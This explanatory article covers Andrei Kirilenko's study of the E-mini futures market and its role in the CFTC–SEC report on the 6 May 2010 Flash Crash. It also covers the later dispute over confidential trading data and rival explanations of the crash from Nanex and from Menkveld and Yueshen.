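# Andrei Kirilenko and the CFTC–SEC report on the Flash Crash of May 2010

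## The crash, the inquiry and Kirilenko's part in it

Andrei Kirilenko is a financial economist who worked from 2008 to 2012 at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures markets. He is best known for a study of the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share and futures prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and then recovered almost as fast. The staffs of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the share markets, investigated the crash together. Their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, traced the fall to a large automated sale of stock index futures and to the way other trading programs reacted to it. For the futures part of that account, they drew on Kirilenko's study, which he wrote with three co-authors.

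### The E-mini and the crash

A futures contract commits two parties to a trade at a later date, at a price they fix now. Nobody can deliver a share index, so with index futures the losing side pays the winning side the difference in cash. Investors use these contracts to bet on the whole market or to protect themselves against its movements. A fund that holds shares and fears a fall can sell index futures. If prices fall, its gain on the futures offsets some or all of its loss on the shares.

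The E-mini is an electronically traded futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, part of CME Group, introduced it in 1997. One contract is worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 on the day of the crash, and its price moves in steps ("ticks") of a quarter of an index point. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reports that more money changes hands in the E-mini than in any other US share index product, and treats it as the place where traders set the price of the US stock market as a whole. A sudden fall in the E-mini's price spreads to individual shares very quickly.

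An exchange's order book lists the buy and sell orders waiting for a match. If the best buy orders are for 100 contracts at 1,120.00 and 200 contracts at 1,119.75, someone who sells 250 contracts at once takes all of the first 100 and 150 of the next 200, and the price drops by a tick. The seller's order is aggressive because it trades immediately against orders already in the book, which are passive. Sellers can also be passive, by offering contracts a little above the best buy order and waiting for buyers.

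Depth is the number of contracts on offer in the order book, on one side or both. It differs from trading volume, which counts completed trades. A market can have enormous volume and almost no depth if the same contracts pass rapidly between traders while few people leave orders waiting. Even a modest aggressive order then moves the price a long way. Traders call a market liquid when they can buy or sell a lot without moving the price much, and on 6 May that liquidity failed.

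Prices had been falling since the start of the day on news of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern Time a mutual fund group, which press reports later identified as Waddell & Reed, began using an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Over the next 13 minutes the E-mini fell 5.1%, and the waiting buy orders shrank to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's depth. Kirilenko and colleagues found that trading volume per minute across the whole episode was nearly eight times what it had been earlier in the day. At 2:45:28 a safety mechanism at the exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the contract had risen 6.4% from its low.

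Some individual shares and exchange-traded funds (funds whose units trade like shares) did much worse while the E-mini was recovering. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from the security's 2:40 level, a few of them at a penny or less. The exchanges cancelled those trades.

### How the two staffs worked

The CFTC and SEC published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) twelve days after the crash. At that point their staffs had several working hypotheses. Falling prices in index products might have pulled down individual shares, electronic market makers might have withdrawn, and exchanges with different rules for slowing trade might have worked against one another. The staffs had found no sign of a mistyped order, hacking or terrorism, but they did not rule these out completely.

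On the futures side, CFTC staff looked most closely at the ten largest buyers and ten largest sellers among the thousands of accounts that had traded the E-mini between 2:00 and 3:00. Most had both bought and sold, but one had only sold. It entered the market at around 2:32 and finished at around 2:51, accounting for about 9% of the volume in that period, and it kept selling as the price recovered. The May report therefore already included the large seller, but did not name it because the Commodity Exchange Act generally forbids the CFTC to disclose a trader's positions. The staff drew no causal conclusion from the sale. They noted that this trader and others had carried out hedges of similar size before, and they attributed the episode to a "confluence" of economic events, market forces and the workings of the trading system.

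The reason for the caution emerged in October, when Gregg Berman, a senior adviser in the SEC's Division of Trading and Markets, told an industry conference how the analysis had been done (Berman, 2010, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*). The CFTC had known about the 75,000 contracts by 18 May, he said, but could not match the sale to the price. Half of the contracts had traded after 2:45, when the E-mini was rising, and it would have been premature to give the sale a leading role from price and volume alone.

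The two agencies then divided the work, with the CFTC taking the E-mini and the SEC taking the shares. The E-mini trades on one exchange, so the CFTC had its data together within a few weeks. It could also see the whole order book, where buyers had been disappearing further from the current price even though the depth close to it had looked steady for most of the afternoon. Shares trade on many exchanges, each with its own formats and databases, and there was no single record of the orders sent to them. A dedicated SEC team spent from June to the middle of August building one database. Even then, the staff worked minute by minute, because the data suppliers had warned them that no one could reliably reconstruct the market to the millisecond.

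Alongside the data work, teams of twenty or more SEC staff interviewed market makers, high-frequency firms, brokers, asset managers and the exchanges, seeing three or four firms a day at the busiest time. They asked each firm how it normally traded, what it had done that afternoon, and why. CFTC staff had sent formal demands for information to more than 40 large traders and also spoke to the broker that had executed the large sale.

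The share data showed early on that the shortage of buyers in the share market had followed the one in the E-mini, so the cause of the first collapse most likely lay in the CFTC's half of the inquiry. Berman credited a CFTC analysis, "a terrific piece of work that was just published", with finding it. In May, looking only at the large order's effect on prices had led nowhere. The CFTC economists followed E-mini trading second by second and asked how the order affected other traders' behaviour. They concluded that the effect took several minutes to work its way through the market, which would explain why the individual sales did not line up with the price moves. The sale was already known by then, but the argument about how other traders had responded to it was new and came from the Kirilenko paper.

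The 104-page joint report is dated 30 September 2010, but the CFTC (2010) announced its release on 1 October, the same day as the first version of the paper. Both the preliminary and the final report carry a notice that the Commissions have expressed no view on the analysis or conclusions. The findings are therefore those of the staffs, and the commissioners of neither agency adopted them as its position, although the two chairmen praised the work when they released it and said the report "identifies what happened".

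### What the documents show of Kirilenko's role

Kirilenko was a senior financial economist in the CFTC's Office of the Chief Economist at the time of the report, though writers often describe him as the agency's chief economist. The transcript of the CFTC's *Technology Advisory Committee Meeting* (2010), held on 12 October, lists him among the speakers under the more junior title. He was promoted to chief economist on 21 December, almost three months after the report. In its announcement, the CFTC (2010) credited him with "a key role" in the review of 6 May and noted that he had received the Chairman's Award for Excellence, the agency's highest honour, that year. He had joined the CFTC in May 2008 after twelve years at the International Monetary Fund, and held a doctorate in economics from the University of Pennsylvania.

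Kirilenko also worked on the joint report itself. Commissioner Scott O'Malia, who chaired the October meeting, introduced him as one of the CFTC staff who had worked on it, and the Reuters reporter Rampton placed him on the joint investigating team in *CFTC names flash crash expert as chief economist*. Neither said that he led the team or wrote any particular passage.

The link between the report and the paper is better documented. Footnote 22 of the joint report cites the paper, and in a later version Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that the report's narrative of the triggering event rested "in part" on their preliminary analysis. Kirilenko had similarly told the advisory committee that the paper supplied the analytical foundation for some of the report's statements. There seems no reason to claim more than this. The paper deals only with the E-mini, and the report's account of why some shares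 traded at a penny comes from the SEC's database and the interviews.

Kirilenko's own contribution to the paper is harder to identify. The four names are in alphabetical order, as is usual in economics, so his being listed first doesn't indicate a larger role. His co-authors were Albert Kyle, a finance professor at the University of Maryland who was working for the CFTC under contract; Mehrdad Samadi, who was at different times an employee and a contractor; and Tugkan Tuzun, another contractor. As far as the record shows, the method and the results belong to all four. Kirilenko was the one who presented them in public and answered for them.

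At the October meeting, Kirilenko explained why the paper deserved more trust than the analyses that outsiders had begun to publish. Its main source was the audit trail, the exchange's confidential record of every trade. From this the economists could see which accounts were on either side of each trade, where it came in the sequence, and whose order had been waiting and whose had come in against it. "So we're not guessing anything," Kirilenko told the committee. That is fair for completed trades, but a record of trades leaves out orders that were cancelled before anyone traded against them. Such orders were later central to the prosecution of the trader Navinder Sarao.

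Kirilenko also gave his clearest explanation of the crash at the meeting. Gary Gensler, the CFTC's chairman, asked why the seller's program had not been protected by its limit of 9% of trading volume. Kirilenko compared such a program to a cargo truck told to go with the traffic, with no speed limit of its own. Normally the truck makes no difference to the traffic. On 6 May, he said, other traders reacted to the sale by adjusting their positions, which raised the volume, and the program then sold faster because volume had risen. He added that if a single huge order had emptied the book at once, no report would have been needed to explain it. When Gensler pressed him on whether the program had a price limit, he said that the staff knew of none, although each order it sent did carry a price. Bryan Durkin of CME Group made a different case at the meeting, stressing how small the order was compared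 with the day's total volume.

### The complaint about confidential data

The audit trail gave the paper its authority, but it also made this and similar papers sensitive for the exchange and the firms that traded there. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the CFTC vetted the study carefully before its first release. Senior staff, the chairman's office and the divisions responsible for market oversight, legal advice and enforcement reviewed how the authors had aggregated the data and presented the results, and the commissioners received a briefing. The review was a check on what the public could safely see and did not make the paper an official document. Its authors have always presented the views in it as their own.

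In December 2012, the CFTC received a complaint that economists in its chief economist's office had misused confidential trading data. The complaint also questioned whether the agency could lawfully let them use such data for research. GlobalCapital's *CME Prompts CFTC To Close Research Program* recounts that Reuters obtained the letter through a freedom of information request and in April 2013 identified the sender as CME Group. CME worried that published research might let outsiders work out the private strategies of high-frequency firms, according to *Restricting Access to Regulatory Data* (2013), a statement by the Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee, a group of academics who comment on financial regulation.

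CFTC managers looked into the complaint for two days, then shut down the research programme and barred its economists from publishing or presenting papers, according to the agency's *Semiannual Report of the Office of the Inspector General* (2014). In January 2013 Gensler had asked the inspector general, the CFTC's internal watchdog, to look into the matter. The number of economists attached to the chief economist's office fell from 39 to 11 in about a year, according to *Good Data Bad Data Part II* (2014), a blog post by Themis Trading, a brokerage firm that has long criticised high-frequency trading.

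It is unclear whether the complaint had anything to do with the Flash Crash study. Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that the CFTC shut off academic access to the data "after the publication of our initial results", which is true, but it happened more than two years after. Themis Trading pointed to two other papers as the cause, one on the trading profits of high-frequency firms, which Kirilenko co-wrote, and one by Adam Clark-Joseph on how such firms probe the market with small orders. The firm offered no document as evidence, but both papers are much closer in time to the complaint than the Flash Crash study. Kirilenko's departure looks unconnected, because the CFTC (2012) had announced in June, six months before the letter, that he would leave at the end of the year. He went to the MIT Sloan School of Management as a professor of the practice of finance, and later held posts at Imperial College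 London and the University of Cambridge.

The Inspector General issued his review on 21 February 2014. He concluded that the law allowed the CFTC to use confidential trading data for research, and he found insufficient evidence that anyone had misused or disclosed it. But the agency had so few controls on who used the data and who took it away that he could not rule out misuse, and he thought the same weakness probably existed throughout the agency. He was more critical of the new procedure for approving papers. In October 2013, after more than eight months, managers had released only three of the 24 papers awaiting approval, and some of those held up contained no confidential data. Management strongly disagreed with his treatment of the facts and the law, but promised to speed up approvals. Two years later, the CFTC Office of the Inspector General (2016) reported progress, but also reported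 that the chief economist's office was restricting research that might be controversial.

The CFTC cleared the revised Flash Crash paper for public distribution on 21 February 2014, the same day as the review. Kirilenko and colleagues had wanted to estimate directly how much high-frequency traders cost slower market makers by getting in ahead of them. The long closure left them without access to the data, so they had to use patterns consistent with such a cost instead. The *Journal of Finance* published the paper in 2017, almost seven years after the two staffs had relied on its first version.

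## What the trading records and interviews showed

When Kirilenko presented the findings to the CFTC's advisory committee in October 2010, Gary Gensler summarized them as a sequence in which liquidity had thinned by 2:30 p.m., a large trade then put pressure on the market, and trading in shares broke down afterward. "That is exactly right," Kirilenko answered, according to the CFTC transcript. The CFTC and SEC staffs found the loss of liquidity in the order books and the effect of the large trade in the audit trail. For the breakdown in share trading, they relied heavily on what trading firms told them.

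### The fall in the E-mini

The two staffs used about five billion records to rebuild the order books for the E-mini, for SPY (an exchange-traded fund that tracks the S&P 500) and for the shares in the index. The E-mini's book contained buy orders for more than 100,000 contracts early on 6 May, but fewer than 1,050 by 2:45:28 p.m. Kirilenko told the committee that sell orders had fallen just as sharply.

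The large seller's program, which the staffs called the Sell Algorithm, started at 2:32. According to the joint report, it targeted 9% of the previous minute's trading volume "without regard to price or time", a passage Kirilenko and colleagues quote in the published version of their paper. The program produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position since the start of the year.

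The first buyers included high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell all day without building a large position, as well as slower market makers and some investors who wanted to keep the contracts. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought E-minis while selling SPY or individual shares, which carried the selling into the share market. By 2:45 the sell program had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts, for about $1.9 billion.

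High-frequency traders had bought some 3,000 contracts in the first ten minutes. Shortly before trading stopped, they sold about 2,000 of them with aggressive orders, and the price dropped further. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading in those 14 seconds, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Kirilenko and colleagues called this a "hot potato" effect. High-frequency traders were often selling to one another, so volume soared while few of the contracts went to buyers who held on to them.

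At 2:45:28, the exchange's Stop Logic mechanism halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The mechanism guards against chains of stop orders, which turn into sales once the price falls to a chosen level and can trigger one another. It halts trading if such a chain would move the E-mini by more than six index points. During the halt, traders could enter, change and cancel orders. The exchange then restarted trading with an auction like the one that opens each day.

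### The Sell Algorithm's feedback loop

Bryan Durkin, the chief operating officer of the exchange's parent company, told the committee that the sale went in as three orders of 25,000 contracts, each with a target of 3% of trading volume, and that the program broke each of them into more than 1,000 smaller orders of random size. He said the program first placed these above the best buy order, to wait for buyers, and lowered the price in steps when it needed to keep up with its target. Kirilenko said that about half of the sales were aggressive and half passive.

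A target of this kind usually protects the seller, because the program slows down when the market is quiet. The protection fails if volume rises for reasons unrelated to demand. For example, if 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, a program with a 9% target sells 1,800 in the next. If traders then start passing contracts among themselves and volume doubles to 40,000, the program sells 3,600, even though there are no new buyers who intend to keep them. The traders who buy those contracts soon want to sell them too, which adds to the volume and speeds up the program again.

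At 9%, the loop can keep growing by itself only if each contract the program sells leads to more than about eleven contracts of trading (1 divided by 0.09) in the minute that determines its next sales. Below that figure, each round adds less than the one before and the loop fades.

The real volumes were similar in scale to those in the example. According to CME Group, traders bought and sold 73,880 E-mini contracts in the five minutes from 2:30, or about 14,800 a minute, and 247,653 in the five minutes from 2:40, or about 49,500 a minute. A 9% share would have meant selling roughly 1,300 contracts a minute at the beginning and 4,500 towards the end. The 35,000 contracts that the program actually sold by 2:45 were closer to 8% of the volume since 2:32, which is about what one would expect from a program that follows the previous minute's volume while volume is rising. Kirilenko made a similar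 point with his cargo truck, saying it would be wrong to describe the truck as slowing down when it is only accelerating less than the traffic around it.

Showing that the sale caused the extra trading is harder. Kirilenko and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the responses of different traders had produced volume 14 times the size of the 75,000-contract sale, as contracts passed from hand to hand. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because whenever a program sells 9% of volume, total volume is about eleven times the size of its sale, whoever started the trading.

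At the October meeting, Kirilenko distinguished the final burst of trading from the minutes before it, when high-frequency traders had reached their usual limit and were reducing their positions. He said the volume from that earlier selling was "possibly something that the algorithm has responded to". He said the program "may or may not" have responded to the burst, which he saw mainly as a sign that longer-term buyers were missing. The timing supports his view, because the burst ended one second before the halt, so the program, which worked from the previous minute's volume, had very little time to react to it. If the loop did serious damage, it did so before the hot-potato trading peaked.

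### The second collapse, in individual shares

Selling by arbitrageurs can explain why shares fell along with the E-mini, but not why the consulting firm Accenture traded at a penny while the E-mini was already recovering. Kirilenko told the committee that the rebuilt order books had made it reasonably clear how the fall spread between markets, but that the staffs had needed interviews to understand the penny trades.

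Firms described much the same sequence. Large price moves set off automatic pauses in their trading systems. Staff then checked the systems and decided how much risk to accept, and some decided to stop offering to trade. Brokers and trading firms often "internalise" customers' orders, filling them from their own holdings instead of sending them to an exchange. That afternoon some firms sent these orders straight to the exchanges, so more sell orders arrived just as buyers were leaving.

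Many of the sell orders were ordinary investors' stop-loss orders, triggered by the fall in prices. With the real buyers gone, some of these orders traded against "stub quotes". Market makers posted these buy orders at absurd prices, such as a penny, to satisfy a formal duty to quote, and didn't expect anyone to trade against them. Commissioner O'Malia listed the stub quote system among the flaws the crash had exposed.

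Firms explaining their own conduct after a crash have an obvious reason to describe leaving the market as prudent. But their accounts fit the order in which buyers disappeared, first from the E-mini and then from shares. The accounts also limit how much can be blamed on the large seller. Gensler said he didn't read the report as claiming that the futures sale had caused shares to trade at a penny, and Kirilenko agreed with that summary.

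### How the Kirilenko paper sorted the traders

Kirilenko and colleagues wanted to know who had bought and sold E-minis during the fall, and whether the traders who normally act as intermediaries between buyers and sellers had behaved differently. E-mini traders have no official labels such as "dealer" or "market maker", so the researchers sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how much they traded and how large a position they held.

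They began with the three days before the crash, 3 to 5 May. An account counted as an intermediary if it passed three tests in the published version of the paper:

- It traded at least ten contracts on at least one of the three days.
- Its net position at the end of the day averaged no more than 5% of its trading volume. An account that bought 52 contracts and sold 48 would pass, and one that bought 55 and sold 45 would fail.
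- Its position from minute to minute stayed close to where it ended the day. The typical gap (the root mean square over the day's 405 minutes) could average no more than 0.5% of volume.

The 16 intermediaries with the most trades counted as high-frequency traders, and the rest counted as market makers. The cut-off fell at a large gap in activity between the 16th account and the 17th. Both groups kept their labels on 6 May whatever they did that day. Without this rule, a high-frequency trader who had panicked and built up a huge position would have dropped out of the category, and the group would have looked calm by definition.

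Kirilenko and his co-authors reclassified all other accounts each day. Accounts that traded fewer than ten contracts were small traders. Fundamental buyers and sellers ended the day with a net position of at least 15% of their trading volume, and the large seller belonged to this group. The paper called the remaining accounts, 5,808 on 6 May, opportunistic traders. This group included many of the arbitrageurs.

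Other work partly supports this sorting of accounts. Kirilenko and colleagues report that Adam Clark-Joseph applied their method to data that included order messages, and confirmed that the accounts they called high-frequency traders did operate in milliseconds. But they acknowledge that their 16 accounts, chosen by their behaviour in one contract over three days, may represent only some high-frequency strategies.

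### Who sold, who bought and who ran out of room

During the fall, fundamental sellers sold 83,599 more contracts than they bought, and fundamental buyers bought 49,665 more than they sold. Other traders bought the remaining contracts, about 34,000, which is close to the 35,000 that the large seller had sold by then. Without those sales, fundamental buying and selling would have nearly balanced, although buyers would presumably have bought less if the price had not fallen so far.

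Intermediaries could not fill a gap of that size. The published version gives these figures for the two groups:

| | High-frequency traders | Market makers |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts active on an average day, 3–5 May | 15 | 189 |
| Share of trading volume, 3–5 May | 34.2% | 10.5% |
| Share of trading volume, 6 May | 28.6% | 9.0% |
| Aggressive share of their own volume, 3–5 May | 49.9% | 35.0% |
| Aggressive share of their own volume, 6 May | 46.6% | 32.5% |
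| Largest net position on any of the four days | about 4,000 contracts | about 1,500 contracts |

High-frequency traders took part in more than a quarter of all trading on the day of the crash, but as a group they never held more than about a twentieth of what the large seller wanted to sell. This fits a 2008 model by the economists Jennifer Huang and Jiang Wang, in which a market can crash without bad news. Staying in the market all day is costly, so market makers take on only limited risk. When a sale is larger than they can absorb, the price has to fall until it attracts other buyers.

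Most of the contracts that the intermediaries could not hold on 6 May went to opportunistic traders, who bought about 31,000 more than they sold during the fall. They could hold more than the intermediaries because many were probably selling shares at the same time. In the recovery, fundamental sellers sold even more, a net 110,177 contracts, but the price rose because fundamental buyers now took a net 110,369. In October 2010 Kirilenko still considered it an open question why these buyers had taken so long to arrive.

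### Did the high-frequency traders change their behaviour?

The authors tested this second by second. For each group, they related the change in its inventory (its net position) to recent changes in price:

Δy(t) = α + φ·Δy(t−1) + δ·y(t−1) + Σ βᵢ·Δp(t−i)/0.25 + ε(t), with i running from 0 to 20

In this equation, y is the group's inventory in contracts, Δy is its change from one second to the next, and Δp is the change in price. Dividing by 0.25 converts index points into ticks. The coefficient δ measures how quickly the group returns to its usual inventory, and each β measures how its trading relates to the price change i seconds earlier. The constant α accounts for steady drift, the term in φ accounts for the previous second's trading, and ε is the part of Δy that the equation does not explain.

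From 3 to 5 May, according to the 2014 version, high-frequency traders bought about 32 more contracts in a second when the price rose by one tick than in a second when it didn't change. Market makers sold about 14 more. Their pattern resembles traditional market making, in which a trader buys from people in a hurry to sell and waits for the price to recover. High-frequency traders traded in the direction of the price move, then reversed their trades about ten to twenty seconds later.

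Kirilenko and his co-authors then let every coefficient take a different value during the fall and again during the recovery. For high-frequency traders, only one of the 24 coefficients changed significantly in the fall, about what chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold. Several changed in the recovery, but a test of all the changes together found no significant difference. The market makers' coefficients did change in both phases. Kirilenko had said in 2010 that these slower traders "get run over" by a sharp price move.

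The test found no change in how high-frequency traders behaved during the fall, but it could have missed a modest one because the fall lasted only 808 seconds. That was long enough to reveal a change among market makers. When Kirilenko and his co-authors fitted the equation to 6 May alone, the high-frequency traders' figure of 32 contracts fell to about 11. They attributed this to a thin, volatile market in which less trading accompanied each tick. The equation also cannot separate cause from effect, because traders' inventories and prices affect each other, and the published version draws no causal conclusions from it.

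### From "exacerbated" to "did not change"

The authors' emphasis shifted over the years. In the 2010 and 2011 versions of the paper, they concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made the volatility worse, because they competed with the large seller to sell contracts they had bought earlier and passed contracts rapidly among themselves. The traders' presence had helped at first. At the October meeting, Gary DeWaal of the broker Newedge objected that high-frequency traders had been the ones buying from the mutual fund. Kirilenko agreed that they had bought from it until they reached their limit.

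By 2014 Kirilenko and his colleagues had described a more definite mechanism. They wrote that high-frequency traders "did not cause" the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediacy, the ability to trade at once, ahead of everyone else. In their example, only 100 contracts are left at the best buying price of 1,000.00. Fast traders see that the price is about to drop, sell all 100, and immediately offer to buy 100 at 999.75. If the selling continues, they buy the contracts back a tick lower and share $1,250. If it stops, they can usually buy them back at the price they sold at. Slower market makers, who didn't cancel their orders in time, bear the cost.

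The trading records fit this story. From 3 to 5 May, high-frequency traders accounted for 34% of all aggressive buying but 58% of the last 100 contracts before the price went up. After the rise, their share fell to 15%. On a calm day, this trading brings a price change forward by a few milliseconds. In a falling market, the authors argued, it speeds up the fall and makes market makers even less willing to stay. The joint report's team had rebuilt the order books, but the paper's tests did not use them. Without data on unfilled orders, the authors could not tell whether fast traders were reacting to private information or to other people placing and cancelling orders.

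The main conclusion of the version published in 2017 is that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. Kirilenko and colleagues still describe the aggressive sale of 2,000 contracts before the halt and find that fast traders trade ahead of price moves, but they no longer say how much this contributed to the crash. The versions are compatible, because a strategy that is harmless in a deep market can do damage in a thin one without changing. The 2017 result therefore does not clear high-frequency traders of the charge made in 2010.

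Some figures also changed. Kirilenko and his co-authors put the aggressive share of market makers' trading on 6 May at 44% in 2014 and at 32% in 2017. They had warned that other researchers would probably never be able to validate their results independently because the data were confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which figure is better.

### The proposal for short pauses

Only the 2014 version gave detailed policy advice. It opposed taxes, limits and fees on high-frequency trading, on the grounds that the firms would pass the cost on and the least sophisticated investors would pay most of it. It recommended that exchanges make more use of short halts, especially when buy and sell orders are badly out of balance, followed by an auction to restart trading. During a halt, nobody gains by being first, and traders have to decide together at what price they will return. It cited the five-second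 stop on 6 May as its example.

The timing of the recovery suggests that the halt helped, but the study covered only four days and one contract, with a single halt. When the halt came, the E-mini was already cheap enough to attract buyers, and nobody can say how much longer the fall would have lasted otherwise. The interviews also complicate the case for pausing, because in the share market each firm's system paused separately and some of the people who reviewed those systems decided not to resume trading. Under the 2014 proposal, one exchange would stop everyone at once and bring them back through a common auction. This is easier to arrange for the E-mini, which trades on one exchange, than for shares, which trade on many.

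## Rival accounts from other data and methods

Bryan Durkin of CME Group said at the CFTC committee meeting on 12 October 2010 that Kirilenko's explanation put too much weight on the large order. According to the CFTC transcript, he pointed out that the order's 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-minis traded that day. They made up about 9% of sales during the twenty minutes the program ran, and less than 5% in the worst three and a half minutes. The program sold more than half of them while the price was recovering. Its many small orders included "iceberg" orders, which show other traders only a fraction of their size, so nobody else in the market could have known that they all came from one seller.

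Kirilenko had already addressed some of this in his answers to Gary Gensler and Gary DeWaal. He said that he knew of no overall price limit in the program, that about half of its sales were passive, and that a truck that falls behind speeding traffic isn't braking. The truck comparison was relevant to that morning's news stories, which suggested that the program had slowed down when prices fell. Commissioner Bart Chilton had mentioned the stories at the start of the meeting, and compared the program to a car losing speed on a hill without the driver touching the brakes.

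Every small order had a limit price, as Durkin says, but that does little to show whether the orders were aggressive. If the best buy order is at 1,120.00, an order to sell at 1,119.75 or better has a limit price and still trades at once. Such an order is aggressive, and a program can keep sending new ones at lower limits as the market falls.

### What the small percentages mean

Durkin compared the order with the day's trading volume, of which it was 1.3%. That is a poor measure of the order's size, since volume was huge that day, partly because traders were passing the same contracts around. The order looks much larger next to the buy orders waiting in the book. Berman said the next day that these had fallen from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon, and to 15,000 by 2:40. When the program started, it had more contracts to sell than all the waiting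 buy orders combined. This doesn't prove that the order was too big for the market, because new buyers arrive all the time.

The figure of less than 5% is harder to reconcile with the joint report, because the program was aiming for 9%. Part of the shortfall arose because the program based its selling on the previous minute's volume, so its share fell when volume rose. But this delay alone would have held the share at 5% for three and a half minutes only if volume had grown by 80% every minute, or almost eightfold in all.

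The last burst of trading explains more of it. High-frequency traders' 27,000 contracts were about half of the burst, so some 55,000 contracts changed hands in 14 seconds. At the pace of the previous few minutes, that would have taken about a minute, and the program had almost no time to respond. Leuchtkafer (2010), in a letter to the two agencies' advisory committee, put the order's share of volume in the last 15 seconds at under 1%. Adding the burst to the pace that CME Group reported for 2:40 to 2:45 gives a little over 200,000 contracts for the three and a half minutes. The program's share of the volume outside the burst could have been as high as 6 or 7%.

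By the same rough arithmetic, five per cent of that volume is at most about 11,000 contracts. The program had sold some 35,000 by 2:45, so it must have sold around two thirds of these, or more, before the worst of the fall began at about 2:42.

This weakens one version of the feedback argument, in which the program sells faster and faster until the halt. If the program was managing only 5% of trading volume, each contract it sold would have had to set off more than twenty contracts of trading to keep the loop growing, compared with about eleven at 9%. The figures are weaker evidence against the claim that high-frequency traders and market makers bought as much as they were willing to hold from the program's earlier sales, and then began to sell. Berman held this view, with a delay of a few minutes while other traders reacted.

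A delay of a few minutes is plausible, since traders need time to reach their limits. But allowing for a delay makes the claim hard to test, because anyone who sold heavily at 2:35 could be said to have caused a fall at 2:43. Leuchtkafer, a harsh critic of high-frequency trading, accepted both the low percentages and the joint report. In his reading, the order set off a chain of selling among fast traders in a thin market, and by the end the original seller had "largely exited the market, or couldn't keep up with it".

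### Nanex and the public market data

Nanex, a market data company in Illinois, was the joint report's most persistent critic. Financial Planning's *Data Firm Blames High-Frequency Traders for Flash Crash* recounts the different cause it had proposed in September 2010. At 2:42 someone sold about $125 million of E-minis, and some 25 milliseconds later more than $100 million of exchange-traded funds were sold. Just before these sales, quotes for New York and Nasdaq shares had surged and saturated the data systems. Nanex thought the sales were coordinated and suspected "quote stuffing", in which a trader floods an exchange with orders to slow everyone else down.

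Executives at both exchanges rejected this. A Nasdaq vice president said there was "zero evidence" of quote stuffing, and the executives considered 25 milliseconds an ordinary time for programs to react to a trade in another city. A new cable between Chicago and New York would soon carry messages there and back in 16 milliseconds. The exchanges had an obvious interest in the answer, but Berman also said that the SEC's analysis did not support the theory.

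Nanex then obtained better data from Waddell & Reed, whose share price had dropped by more than 20% since the crash. Waddell & Reed gave Nanex its trading records for 6 May, and the broker Barclays certified them, the trade publication ai-CIO reported that October. The program belonged to Barclays, according to ai-CIO's *Flash Crash Report Points Finger at Wrong Source of Big Trade*. Nanex found that most of the sales had come after the low. It said the program was "very well behaved" and stopped completely when prices fell sharply. It blamed the firms that had bought the contracts and then dumped 2,000 or more at a time. In Euromoney's *Securities trading*, Nanex's chief executive, Eric Hunsader, blamed a single trader who had bought 3,000 of the contracts and resold them all within 50 milliseconds, breaking through all ten levels of buy orders that the exchange shows to the public.

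Public data can show a burst of 3,000 contracts hitting the order book, and Waddell & Reed's records can show when it sold. Neither identifies the other traders, so Nanex could only infer that the firm behind the burst had bought from Waddell & Reed. The CFTC's audit trail identified the accounts on both sides of each trade.

Nanex also argued that the seller had never sent an order that would trade at once. This looks wrong, because about half of the program's sales in the audit trail were aggressive. Kirilenko and colleagues also cite a separate study by the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Zhou Yueshen, who found that half of the seller's orders were limit orders and half were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price.

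The rest of Nanex's account is closer to the joint report than their dispute suggests. In both, fast traders bought the contracts and then sold them aggressively, and the CFTC and SEC staffs had also described a sale of about 2,000 contracts just before the halt. Nanex and the staffs disagreed over which step to call the cause. Chilton told ai-CIO that the large order was only one domino, which fell no harder than the others, "but it was the domino that started the decline". Nanex did not show that fast traders would have had so many contracts to sell if the large seller had stayed out of the market.

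### The seller's own trades

Menkveld, of VU Amsterdam, used the seller's records to test whether the price fell when the program sold. An early draft, whose conclusion is quoted in Themis Trading's *Who Really Did Cause The Flash Crash?* (2013), found that the program's trades did not directly cause any of the steep drops before the halt, but that about 300 milliseconds after those trades, other traders sold heavily and the price fell sharply. Menkveld concluded that no single trader caused the crash and that it resulted from how traders reacted to one another.

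This is good evidence for Berman's argument, though on a much shorter timescale. It fits less well with the joint report's description of a program that sold "without regard to price or time". Menkveld found that the seller had a volume target but "did not follow it blindly", and timed some trades to benefit from brief price rises. A program can time trades this way within a minute and still have no price at which it stops selling, so Chilton and Nanex may each have described part of what it did.

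Menkveld and Yueshen's published paper, *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019), offers a further reason for the size of the fall. When arbitrageurs buy the E-mini and sell SPY, the person selling futures in effect reaches SPY's buyers too. If the arbitrageurs stop, a large seller "only meets local buyers" and has to accept a much lower price, as Menkveld (2017) explained in a summary of the argument.

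Menkveld and Yueshen found signs that this had happened. Yueshen wrote in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that prices for the same shares had drifted apart between exchanges just before the crash, and that the first shares to show such gaps were the first to crash. Later, SPY recovered faster than the E-mini, which the program was still selling. At the worst point, traders could have bought the E-mini for over 1% less than others were offering to pay for SPY. Normally, traders can profit from such a gap with almost no risk, so it closes almost at once. Yueshen put the extra cost to the seller at between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, about 2.4% to 5.6% of the whole order.

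Arbitrage cannot have stopped completely during the fall, because opportunistic traders, many of them probably arbitrageurs, were still buying E-minis heavily. It may have become slower or more expensive at first and broken down later. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive", and their argument adds to the joint report while keeping the large order as the source of the pressure. It also changes the picture of the seller, who lost a lot of money by continuing to sell during the recovery.

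### Could anyone have seen it coming?

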